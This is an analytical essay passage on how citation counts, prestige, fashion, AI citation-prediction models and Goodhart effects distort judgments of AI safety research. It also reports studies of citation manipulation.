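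Citation windows based on calendar years add a further distortion. If a database counts citations until the end of the second year after the publication year, a paper published on 1 January has three years to collect citations and a paper published on 31 December has two. Paper A would have about 33 citations if it were published on 1 January and 20 if it were published on 31 December.

Short citation windows have also given misleading results for real journals. A journal's impact factor is based on recent citations to papers from the previous two years. The impact factor of *Cell*, a biology journal, fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade. Yet Wang and colleagues estimated that a typical *Cell* paper from 1996 would eventually receive 366 citations, while one from 2005 would receive 573. The citations were arriving later, as the characteristic time had risen from 2.4 to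 4 years. At the *New England Journal of Medicine*, this time stayed at about three years, and the impact factor rose along with the estimated final total.

#### How well the model predicts

Wang and colleagues tested the model on *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. They estimated $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each paper's first five years of citations and calculated a range for its total after 30 years. The actual total fell within this range for 93.5% of papers. Three older growth models underestimated citations for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) also reports remarkably good long-term predictions for two classes of papers, but notes that no such model can describe influences like the reputation of an author or journal.

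The result is less useful for recent safety research. The forecasts required five years of citations, and most AI safety papers are younger than that. A forecast range can also contain the eventual total but be too wide to help anyone choose between two papers. The formula uses a single growth rate for the whole literature, whereas AI safety research has recently grown very quickly. If growth speeds up after a paper's first few years, the formula will probably underestimate its later citations, even if they increase only because more researchers are writing.

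Events outside a paper's own history can also make the model's forecasts wrong. Older papers on superconductivity gained new citations in the 1980s after physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Citations to the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks surged only after four decades, when network science emerged.

### Sleeping beauties

A paper that attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular is called a sleeping beauty. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, wanted to find out how common such papers are without choosing an arbitrary minimum length of sleep. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line in between. If $y_t$ is the number of citations in year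 $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line and $t_m$ is the best year, the beauty coefficient is

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - y_t}{\max\{1, y_t\}}.$$

A paper that receives 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 citations in successive years follows a straight line from its first year to its peak, so its coefficient is 0. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 falls short of that line by 2, 4 and 6 in the middle years and scores 12. If its 8 citations came eight years after the first year instead of four, it would score 28. A real physics paper from 1951, which collected few citations until 1994 and peaked in 2000, scored 1,722.

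Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for more than 22 million papers from the sciences and social sciences. Most scores were low, and there was no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Neither random reshuffling of citations nor preferential attachment alone could reproduce the high scores. Many sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis received few citations for more than a century. Ren and colleagues used this technique to score the general ability of AI models.

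Awakenings often come from a different discipline. In physics, the top sleeping beauties were concentrated in a few topics, and papers on the same topic had similar histories. Ke and colleagues suggest that a topic can be premature, so that even famous authors fail to interest their colleagues in it. One of their examples is a paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics.

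Conceptual work on AI safety may be especially prone to this kind of delay. Researchers couldn't test early arguments about deceptive AI systems until suitable models existed, so those arguments would have earned little credit over a short window compared with work on image classifiers, which anyone could extend straight away.

But most neglected papers stay neglected. An author can always say that a paper is asleep and will be taken up later, and nobody can disprove this until much later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) describes an earlier finding that, for papers with almost no citations, the chance of awakening falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. For papers with a few citations, the length of the sleep made less difference. A long period with almost no citations is therefore evidence that a paper will never have much uptake, but it is weaker evidence about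 whether the paper is correct.

Practical use can come early or late regardless of when citations arrive. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each of 852,919 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. The correlation between them was only 0.09. If AI laboratories adopt research in a similar way, companies could have been using a method for years before academics took it up, and waiting for more citations would not show whether engineers will want a method later.

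### Waiting while AI changes

Citation windows of two or three years suit fields whose subject changes little. Suppose instead that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. It would then double six times during a two-year citation window. If the best models could complete one-hour tasks when a paper came out, they could complete 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work, by the end of that window. Over the five years of data that Wang and colleagues used, the length would double 15 times.

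If a paper introduces a test that catches sabotage in one-hour tasks, the two-year count would mostly show how much researchers used the test on models that companies have since replaced. The test might not work on tasks that last a week. If a paper proposes ways to supervise week-long tasks, the count would end just as people became able to try them. A shorter window would suit the first paper better but make the second look even worse.

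Some results should last longer. A proof remains correct when a new model comes out, and a flaw in a statistical method can affect every later experiment that uses the method. A funder could therefore set the citation window by how soon a result would become obsolete if it were right, but the funder would then have to judge the research, which citation counts were supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Awards and reviews that wait on purpose

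NeurIPS and other large machine-learning conferences give test-of-time awards to papers from about ten years earlier. In 2024, ICLR named *Intriguing properties of neural networks* as the runner-up for its award. The paper had shown that a neural network could misclassify an image after changes too small for people to notice, and it led to much of the research on adversarial robustness. By 2024 it already had thousands of citations, so the award added little to what researchers could learn from its citation count.

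An award committee can judge whether a result held up, which a citation count does not show. But ten years is a long wait in AI safety, and most of the safety papers that the three main conferences have accepted will not be that old until the mid-2030s.

LessWrong, the forum where much conceptual safety work appears, reviews posts after a shorter delay. In its annual review, members nominate, discuss and vote on posts from the previous calendar year, which are by then about one to two years old. Unlike most citation data, the review covers research that never became a paper. Reviewers can also explain what they used a post for or why they no longer believe it.

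Comparing the review's ranking with the votes each post received when it was new would show how often readers changed their minds. Close agreement would be hard to interpret, though, because the same people may vote both times and can see the old score. The review is also better at demoting posts that readers once overrated than at finding ones they ignored. Members mostly nominate posts they remember, so the review could miss a sleeping beauty entirely.

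### Training a model to predict citations

An alternative to waiting for citations is to predict them from the paper itself. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define "scientific taste" as the ability to recognise and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations.

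The dataset draws on 2.1 million preprints from before 2025. It pairs papers from the same subcategory and a similar date, keeping a pair if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. This produced 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics and 10% in computer science.

The model, which they call Scientific Judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates. It reasons in writing and then picks the paper that it thinks has more citations. During training it produces eight answers to each question. An answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the training compares it with the other answers to the same question:

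$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}.$$

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 0.58, so training makes it more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. The reward does not depend on whether the papers' claims are true or the model's written reasons are sound.

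#### How accurate the judge was

The main test contained 1,000 new pairs of papers with larger citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. Tong and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the papers in each order, and counted a prediction as correct only if the model was right both times. Someone who flipped a coin for each answer would score about 25%.

| Model | Computer science | Physics | All fields |
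|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| Scientific Judge, trained from Qwen3-30B | 83.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 77.4% | 81.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 86.7% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% |

The training clearly helped. But the judge's overall lead over GPT-5.4 is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be due to chance. That lead came largely from physics, which supplied most of the training pairs. In computer science, the closest of these fields to AI safety, three general-purpose models with no special training beat the judge.

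A language model may also remember which older papers became famous. To reduce this problem, Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. It scored 83.1%, compared with 71.7% before training. It still scored 81.4% on pairs from September to December, after the release of the underlying model, so memory can't explain most of its success.

The citation counts for the 2025 papers came from July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. The test shows that the judge can predict early citations, which is useful to a funder who wants to know what will soon be popular. It doesn't show that the judge can predict which papers people will still use in ten years. In the example above, a judge that correctly predicted early citations would choose paper A over paper B.

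Further tests checked whether the judge had only learned to recognise famous authors or popular subjects. The trained models improved by about 8 to 12 percentage points even when both papers were by the same academic or on closely related topics. A version trained only on computer science also improved in the other fields. On biology preprints, the main judge reached only 70.6%, up from 65.0%.

The judge also predicted referees' scores and online attention, neither of which it had trained on. It picked the ICLR submission with the better referees' scores 88.5% of the time, though this test was fairly easy because it compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of the ratings. It picked the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues take these results as evidence of a general scientific taste. The results could also arise because citations, referees and social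 media all reward abstracts that promise a broad and exciting result, which good research may often have but research that later fails may have too.

#### Ideas that score well with the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge, with an accuracy of 77.3%, to train a generator of research ideas called Scientific Thinker. It takes the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. It produces eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

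After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from later in 2025. Training also raised its average win rate against three leading language models from 30.3% to 54.2%. The trained version beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

These results depend entirely on other language models, and nobody carried out the proposed projects. The three models that competed with the generator also served as the evaluators, predicting which paper would have more citations. Tong and colleagues point out that, as a group, the evaluators chose the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But the generator, unlike the people who wrote those papers, was trained to score well with a similar judge, so the evaluators may be less reliable on its ideas.

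Much of the generator's improvement also didn't require citation data. When Tong and colleagues trained it with an ordinary language model as the judge, it beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the judge was trained on citations. Measured from an even 50%, the first gain is about three quarters of the second.

### Two benchmarks of research taste

Other researchers have used later uptake to set the reference answers for testing AI models. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a "gold-standard" score to each of 300 papers from 1996 to 2023 in six disciplines. Citations account for 29.5% of the score and journal prestige for 15.3%. Another 10.1% depends on how many authors and countries took part, so a paper by an international team can outscore an identical one by a single author. The rest covers such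 things as the range of a paper's references and its distance from earlier work.

Even the score's weights depend on citations and journal prestige. Gao and colleagues measured how well each part of the score predicted one or the other for 998 quantum physics papers, and gave the better predictors more weight. They then used the same weights for medicine and finance. They did not include computer science, and they leave adding human experts' judgments to future work.

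They tested ten language models. Four improved from about 20–33 points out of 100 to 47–52 when they could use tools that look up data about the paper. One tool returns the paper's citation count, so part of the improvement may come only from converting that count into a score. With or without tools, the models' scores for conceptual innovation, semantic novelty and disruptiveness barely correlated with the benchmark's. Without expert judgments, it is hard to tell whether the models are bad at recognising novelty or the benchmark is bad at measuring it.

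In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems propose the research that people go on to do, without using citation counts. They gave the systems the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers from January to August 2026, looking at which earlier work both cited and whether they shared a problem, motivation, approach and plan. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another.

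The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They matched human papers on problems and motivations much more often than on approaches. For example, one human paper trained a large model to reuse the same parts, to reduce the overhead of repeatedly loading parts into memory. An AI proposal for the same problem tried to predict which parts the model would need next, without changing the model. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring them up to the human level.

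Proposals that match nobody's later work could be bad, or they could be good ideas that the field has missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers. The reviewers did not know which were which. The AI proposals averaged about 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers about 71. The gap was 15 points for proposals that matched later work and 26 for those that did not, which suggests that the unmatched ideas were mostly weaker.

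That comparison probably favours the human papers. The human researchers had already done the research and could drop approaches that failed, while the AI systems could only plan. The reviewers also classified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so they could often guess which kind they were reading.

Among the six models tested, a model's agreement with later research was also a poor guide to the quality of its proposals, which suggests that anticipating what a field will do and proposing good research are different skills. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet its overall rating was close to that of the human papers.

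None of the four areas was AI safety. Zhong and colleagues cite a study by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) in which AI judges did worse than experts at comparing AI safety proposals. They also cite work by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas at first had an advantage over human ones, but it narrowed once people carried the ideas out.

### What a forecast inherits from citations

A model trained on citations learns from the counts on the day of collection. If Tong and colleagues had collected papers A and B five years after publication, the counts would have been 55 and 35. That gap is large enough for the pair to qualify for their training set, so the judge would have earned a reward for choosing paper A and none for choosing paper B, which eventually receives three times as many citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can arrive late and suggest modelling the delay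 in future work.

The judge also can't learn from research that has no citation record, which probably includes much of the theory and strategy work on AI safety.

Even a perfect forecast of citations is only as good a guide to value as citations are. Suppose the more cited of two papers is the more valuable one with probability $q$, and the judge picks the more cited paper with probability $a$. If its mistakes have nothing to do with value, it picks the more valuable paper with probability

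$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With the judge's accuracy of 82.7% and a hypothetical $q$ of 65%, the formula gives about 60%. A judge that never made a mistake about citations would reach 65%. If $q$ were 50%, the judge would do no better than a coin flip, however well it predicted citations. The real figure could be higher if the judge tends to miss the papers that became popular without deserving it, but its training rewards it for predicting their popularity too.

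A forecast made from a paper's abstract can't reflect what people learn when they try to build on the result. In this respect, it is more like a referee's first impression than evidence of actual uptake.

Forecasts could still help evaluators interpret uptake. Suppose two safety methods each have ten citations after two years, but the judge had predicted five for one and sixty for the other. The second method looked attractive, but few people took it up. Perhaps they tried it and it failed, or a rival method came out in the same month. An evaluator could ask a few of its most likely users why, which would take days rather than years.

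## Popularity, prestige and fashion

A method may also attract few users because of bad luck early on. Researchers find much of what they read through other papers' reference lists, search results and colleagues, so a paper cited in its first months reaches more readers, some of whom cite it too. As a result, two equally good papers can end up with different citation counts, even if nobody tries to inflate them.

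In 1968, Merton argued that well-known scientists get credit for a discovery more easily than obscure ones (described in Larivière and Gingras, 2009, *The impact factor's Matthew effect*). He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Preferential attachment, one of the three parts of Wang, Song and Barabási's citation model, applies the same idea to papers.

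### How an early lead grows

In the simplest case, two equally good papers, A and B, start with no citations. Each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to its citations plus one. If A has $a$ citations and B has $b$, the next one goes to A with probability

$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+2}.$$

Paper A has a 1/2 chance of getting the first citation. If it does, it has a 2/3 chance of getting the second, and if it gets that too, a 3/4 chance of getting the third. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and putting it back with another of the same colour.

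After any number of citations, every possible split between papers A and B is equally likely. If A gets $a$ of the $n$ citations and B gets $b$, any particular order of those citations has probability $a!\,b!/(n+1)!$. There are $n!/(a!\,b!)$ such orders, so each split has probability $1/(n+1)$.

In the long run, A's share of the citations is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time it is below 1/4 or above 3/4, so one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other. A fifth of the time, one has at least nine times as many. If an independent coin flip decided each citation, a gap of three to one or more after 100 citations would happen less than once in a million tries.

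The first few citations matter most. Of two papers, the one that gets the first citation has a 75% chance of having more citations in the long run, and one that gets the first three has about a 94% chance.

Real papers also differ in quality. Suppose that A is twice as likely as B to get the next citation when they have the same number. If B happens to get the first one, that cancels A's advantage for the moment, and the two are equally likely to get the second. If the process went on forever, A would eventually collect almost all the citations. But interest in most papers fades, so B may still be ahead when the citations stop.

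### Copying choices without seeing results

Sensible researchers can also go wrong by inferring a method's quality from how many others use it. Economists call the result an information cascade. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method that has an even chance of working. Each runs a quick private test that gives the right answer two thirds of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their test results.

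The first researcher follows her test. If the second researcher's test agrees with her choice, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he flips a coin. If both adopt the method, the third researcher should adopt it even if her test fails. Two adoptions have a probability of 5/9 if the method works and 2/9 if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Her failed test has a ratio of 1/2, so the combined ratio of 1.25 still favours the method. Everyone after her is in the same position and also adopts it.

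In this example, when a method doesn't work, the researchers still end up adopting it about 29% of the time, and they reject a working method just as often. If they had pooled the results of a hundred tests, the majority result would almost always have been right. An outsider who sees a thousand users learns no more than one who sees only the first two, because the later users would have adopted the method whatever their own tests showed.

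Cascades break easily when people publish their results. When Google DeepMind reported its comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes, other researchers could examine the evidence themselves. They can't do this when a team tries a method and drops it without publishing the results, which makes mistaken cascades more likely.

### An experiment with unknown songs

It is hard to tell from citation data alone whether popularity causes success, because good papers may become popular on their merits. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) separated the effect of popularity from that of merit by creating a music market called Music Lab. The study randomly assigned participants to choose songs either independently or after seeing what earlier participants had downloaded. It divided the participants who saw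 this information among several worlds, each with its own download counts, so the same song could become a hit in one world and fail in another.

Salganik and colleagues let 14,341 participants download songs they had never heard before. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. The researchers report that the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but that any other result was possible. A later version with 2,930 participants and 48 songs gave similar results, even though the participants differed considerably in background and behaviour.

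Popularity could influence researchers less or more than it influences music listeners. A researcher who spends months on a method may discover that it fails, whereas a listener has little reason to reconsider a download. But researchers can test only a few of their field's methods, while a listener can try many songs in an evening. The music experiment also measured quality by what people chose on their own. By that standard, a paper with a misleading abstract would count as good if most readers, each judging alone, believed the abstract.

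If citations work similarly, a safety paper near the top of a ranking is probably better in some respect than one near the bottom. The order of the papers in between could depend much more on chance.

### The same paper in two journals

Larivière and Gingras used papers published in two different journals as a natural experiment. They searched the Web of Science for pairs with the same title, first author and number of references, and found 4,532 in which one journal had a higher impact factor than the other. Since the two copies should be equally good, a consistent difference in citations should come from the journals.

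When the same paper appeared in two journals, the copy in the higher-impact journal averaged 11.9 citations, compared with 6.33 for the other. The higher-impact copy had more citations in 43.6% of pairs and fewer in 22.2%. The rest were ties, mostly because nobody had cited either copy. After normalising for field, the averages still differed, at 1.04 and 0.63, so the same work could look slightly above average or well below it depending on the journal.

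| Field | Pairs | Average citations in the higher-impact journal | Average citations in the lower-impact journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 1,342 | 21.46 | 12.08 |
| Engineering and technology | 961 | 5.02 | 1.78 |
| Physics | 571 | 10.02 | 3.57 |
| Chemistry | 272 | 5.90 | 5.19 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 5.00 | 5.05 |

Mathematics is the exception, perhaps because mathematicians judge a proof by reading it and care less about where it appeared. The same might be true of theoretical work on AI safety. But 74 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

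The results don't show how much of the difference comes from prestige, because a higher-impact journal may also have more readers. Some of the matched pairs may also not have been identical. Earlier publication is a less likely explanation. *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that 55% of the copies published in a later year were in the journal with the higher relative impact factor. It also found that duplicates in the natural and medical sciences tend to appear in lower-impact journals and receive fewer citations, so the gap could be larger or smaller for papers in the most prestigious journals.

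In AI safety, a laboratory's name or a famous co-author may add more to a paper's prestige than a journal does, since many papers first appear online. Two teams published papers on inoculation prompting in the same month, which allows a rough comparison. If one paper were later cited twice as often as the other, the difference could come from its authors' connections or from its experiments, since the papers were not duplicates.

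An evaluator should therefore consider who published a result. Suppose a famous laboratory's name doubles every paper's chance of high uptake, from 40% to 80% for valuable papers and from 10% to 20% for others. High uptake still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but its absence is a worse sign for a famous laboratory's paper. Without high uptake, that paper's chance of being valuable falls from 20% to about 6%, compared with 14% for a paper from an unknown group. If the name helps weak papers more, so that 40% of them reach high uptake, the likelihood ratio for high uptake falls to 2.

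### Why AI safety may be prone to fashion

Some areas of AI safety are so small that a few people's decisions can noticeably change the number of papers. One review estimated that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. At that size, the area would lose between a sixth and a third of its workforce if a team of ten changed direction. Citation counts from Strauss and colleagues suggest that leading laboratories also have large audiences, so many researchers will notice which methods these companies choose.

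Shared mentors can make many papers reflect a single judgment. Suppose a mentor takes on five trainees every six months and gives each a project on her favourite method. After two years there are 20 papers, but the trainees have mostly relied on her view that the method is promising. If $n$ people's judgments all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as reliable as that of

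$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 judgments are worth about 1.9 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two.

Free tools also affect which methods people choose. A student with three months for a project might get a first result in two weeks with a free sparse autoencoder, but need ten weeks to build the tools for a rival method. She could reasonably choose the autoencoder even if she thinks the rival is more likely to work, so her choice mostly reflects how much time each method would take her.

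As more people use a method, there are more tutorials for it, more colleagues who can answer questions, and more experts whom funders can ask to review proposals that use it. This gives new students more reason to choose the method, whether or not it has produced any new useful results.

### When concentration makes sense

Researchers may concentrate on a method because they have good reason to think it is promising. If several groups study the same models with the same tools, they can compare results, find one another's mistakes and avoid duplicating software. A field that spread its people evenly over every idea might never develop any of them far enough to test it fairly. On this view, releasing free sparse autoencoders made research on them more valuable as well as cheaper.

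The number of papers can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that it will rise. Other data could help to separate them.

| Evidence | If researchers follow promise | If researchers follow popularity |
|---|---|---|
| New projects after a convincing negative test | They fall once people have had time to read it | They hardly change |
| New publicity for an old result, with no new evidence | It has little effect on new projects | New projects increase |
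| Private forecasts of whether the method will work | Users are more optimistic than other researchers, and are often right | Users are no more optimistic, or are often wrong |
| Findings by groups that arrive late | They hold up and add something that simpler methods miss | They mostly repeat earlier work or fail further tests |

These tests need project start dates as well as publication dates. Funders could find the start dates in grant applications. They could also ask applicants how likely they think their method is to work, and how much their choice depended on available tools or a supervisor's advice.

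Many patterns in the existing data fit both explanations. In the dataset of 521 safety contributions, 330 used AI models of a known kind. About 26% of these used only open-weight models, which anyone can download, compared with 13% of the highly cited ones. Contributions that used both open and closed models were more common among the highly cited. Their authors may have had more money and better-known colleagues. But a result that holds for many kinds of model is more convincing, so readers may have had good reason to cite these papers more.

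A funder could test its own decisions with a small version of Music Lab, randomly assigning reviewers to see proposals with or without the applicants' citation counts and affiliations. If this information greatly changed the ranking, the funder would know that it was partly rewarding earlier popularity. But the experiment wouldn't show which ranking was better, because an applicant's record may contain evidence of skill.

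### References that language models suggest

Language models could strengthen this feedback if they mostly suggest papers that many people already discuss. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening text of 166 machine-learning papers, with the citations made anonymous, and asked it to suggest the references. The papers had appeared online after the model's training data ended. The suggested references that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' actual references. A gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

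In a larger study across many fields, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for references for 10,000 papers. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* reports that about 90% of the real papers GPT-4o suggested were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the 10,000 papers' own references. The gap remained when the researchers compared the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most cited references. This comparison helps address the possibility that the model might have been better at recalling real details of famous papers, since more than half of its suggestions had no match in the database.

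The choice of prompt can exaggerate language models' preference for famous papers. Naser (2026) tested ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, and the median citation count of the real papers each model suggested ranged from 359 to 1,133. But Naser asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so famous papers were often the right answer. All ten models invented references more often when asked for recent ones. Naser also found that when at least three models suggested the same paper, it was real 95.6% of the time. This is a useful check, but people who rely on it will probably favour famous papers even more, since several models are likely to suggest those.

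A model's preference for highly cited papers also depends on the purpose of the citation. Liu and colleagues had models replace authors' citing sentences, and the preference was strongest when the new sentence supported the cited work. It was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two of the six models chose papers with fewer citations than the authors' own choices. The models also rarely cited the authors or their direct collaborators, who made up at most 1.6% of the models' citations, compared with 7–10% of the authors'. In a small field, a model could therefore reduce favouritism towards colleagues while adding to the advantage of highly cited papers.

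*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models were more likely to recommend highly cited papers than less cited ones, but that in areas such as machine learning, the papers they recommended had fewer citations than the key literature. Both findings can hold because the key literature is cited far more than most papers.

How much a model's preference for famous papers would distort citation counts depends partly on how steeply that preference rises with fame. If the chance of a new citation in the urn example were proportional to (citations + 1)², the paper that got the first citation would have about a 54% chance of getting every later one. Under the original rule, the other paper would be certain to get some eventually. No study has shown that language models follow the steeper rule, but the example shows that a modest change in individual choices could greatly increase inequality.

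Published research, by contrast, suggests that people who use language models tend to read and cite less-cited work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 and looked for signs of language-model writing in the abstracts. After researchers began using these models, the works they cited had about 2.3% lower citation impact than expected from comparable non-users, and were about 0.4 years younger on average. When Microsoft added AI chat to Bing in 2023, people who came to preprints through Bing began to read less-cited papers, compared with people who came through Google.

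Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models caused these changes. An author who uses a model to polish an abstract may choose every reference without it, and early adopters may have been changing their habits anyway. But their results can be reconciled with the experiments, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o had to suggest papers from memory, whereas Bing's chat feature could search the web, and authors can reject suggestions that don't fit. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much models have favoured famous papers in published work, at least up to mid-2024. Newer systems search more and write more of the text themselves, so their effect could differ.

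## What happens when uptake becomes a target

Popularity can distort citation counts even when nobody tries to raise them, and authors have a reason to try once funders, employers or AI companies reward high counts. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes less reliable once someone benefits from raising it.

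Researchers gain from high citation counts. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at ten leading universities for *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. Most of the 574 who replied considered citations when judging candidates for jobs or promotion. Over 60% of those who did got the counts mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine that indexes almost any paper it finds online. The survey went to more than 30,000 people, so the few who replied may not be typical.

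### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and the goal behind it.

Regressional Goodhart happens because any imperfect measure contains error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors. A funder that rewards the ten most cited safety papers of the year will reward some excellent work, and some that was cited often because a famous laboratory happened to mention it.

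In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Among safety papers with 5 to 50 citations, the more cited ones may well be more useful for safety. But citations could badly overstate the safety value of OpenAI's paper on human feedback, which has roughly 13,000, because many of the researchers who cited it probably wanted to build a better chatbot.

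Causal Goodhart happens when an evaluator raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose a funder notices that its most useful projects usually led to talks at large conferences, because organisers invite people with strong results. The funder then pays for all its grantees to give talks. Their citations rise, but their research doesn't improve.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. If a funder paid a bonus whenever an AI laboratory adopted a grantee's method, the grantee could ask a friend at a laboratory to run the method once.

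*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. This seems right, since a measure contains error before anyone treats it as a target. But competition for a high score can make the error larger, and the effect is easy to calculate.

### Choosing the top 1% by uptake

Suppose a result's uptake $U$ is the sum of its value $V$ and independent noise $N$, such as luck, fame and publicity:

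$$U = V + N.$$

In this example, uptake is the sum of value and independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. Value has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 3, so uptake has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, or an uptake of about 5.33. Value accounts for a quarter of the variance in uptake, so on average it also accounts for a quarter of that 5.33. The top 1% by uptake therefore average about 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in value.

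Now suppose that authors compete for uptake by spending more on publicity, and some trade citations, which raises the variance of the noise to 8. Uptake then has a standard deviation of 3, and the top 1% have an average uptake of about 8. Only a ninth of that is value, so their average value is about 0.89.

| Variance of the noise | Average value of the top 1% by uptake | Share of them with below-average value |
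|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | None |
| 3 | 1.33 | About 6% |
| 8 | 0.89 | About 17% |
| 24 | 0.53 | About 29% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls the regressional type the easiest to beat, because an evaluator can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. In the example, that means dividing a result's uptake by four. But the evaluator has to know how noisy the measure is. An evaluator who still divided by four after the noise grew would expect the top 1% to average about 2 in value, more than twice the true figure. The discount also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help a funder choose better papers.

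With normally distributed noise, picking the top results always beats picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail for other kinds of noise. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in value, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower value. This could happen with citation counts because they include many extreme values, but their skew alone doesn't show whether the extremes come from noise or from value.

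The noise may also depend on a paper's value. If researchers with weak papers are more willing to buy or trade citations than those with strong ones, the top group will be worse than in the table.

### Bought citations and GitHub stars

It takes little skill to inflate a Google Scholar profile. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) did it with false papers in *The Google Scholar Experiment*. A decade later, Ibrahim and colleagues invented a researcher at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles under that name. The articles cited only the invented researcher's work, including some nonexistent papers. After the team uploaded them to three preprint websites, Google Scholar credited the researcher with 380 citations and ranked them the 36th most cited in the study of fake news. One website later deleted the articles, but their citations stayed on the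 profile.

The team also bought 50 citations for a fairly small fee from a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The citations appeared within weeks, in five papers. Four of the five were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. In two of the five, the main text mentioned none of the works in the reference list. Other people had received identical batches of citations from the same papers, so the company probably had other customers.

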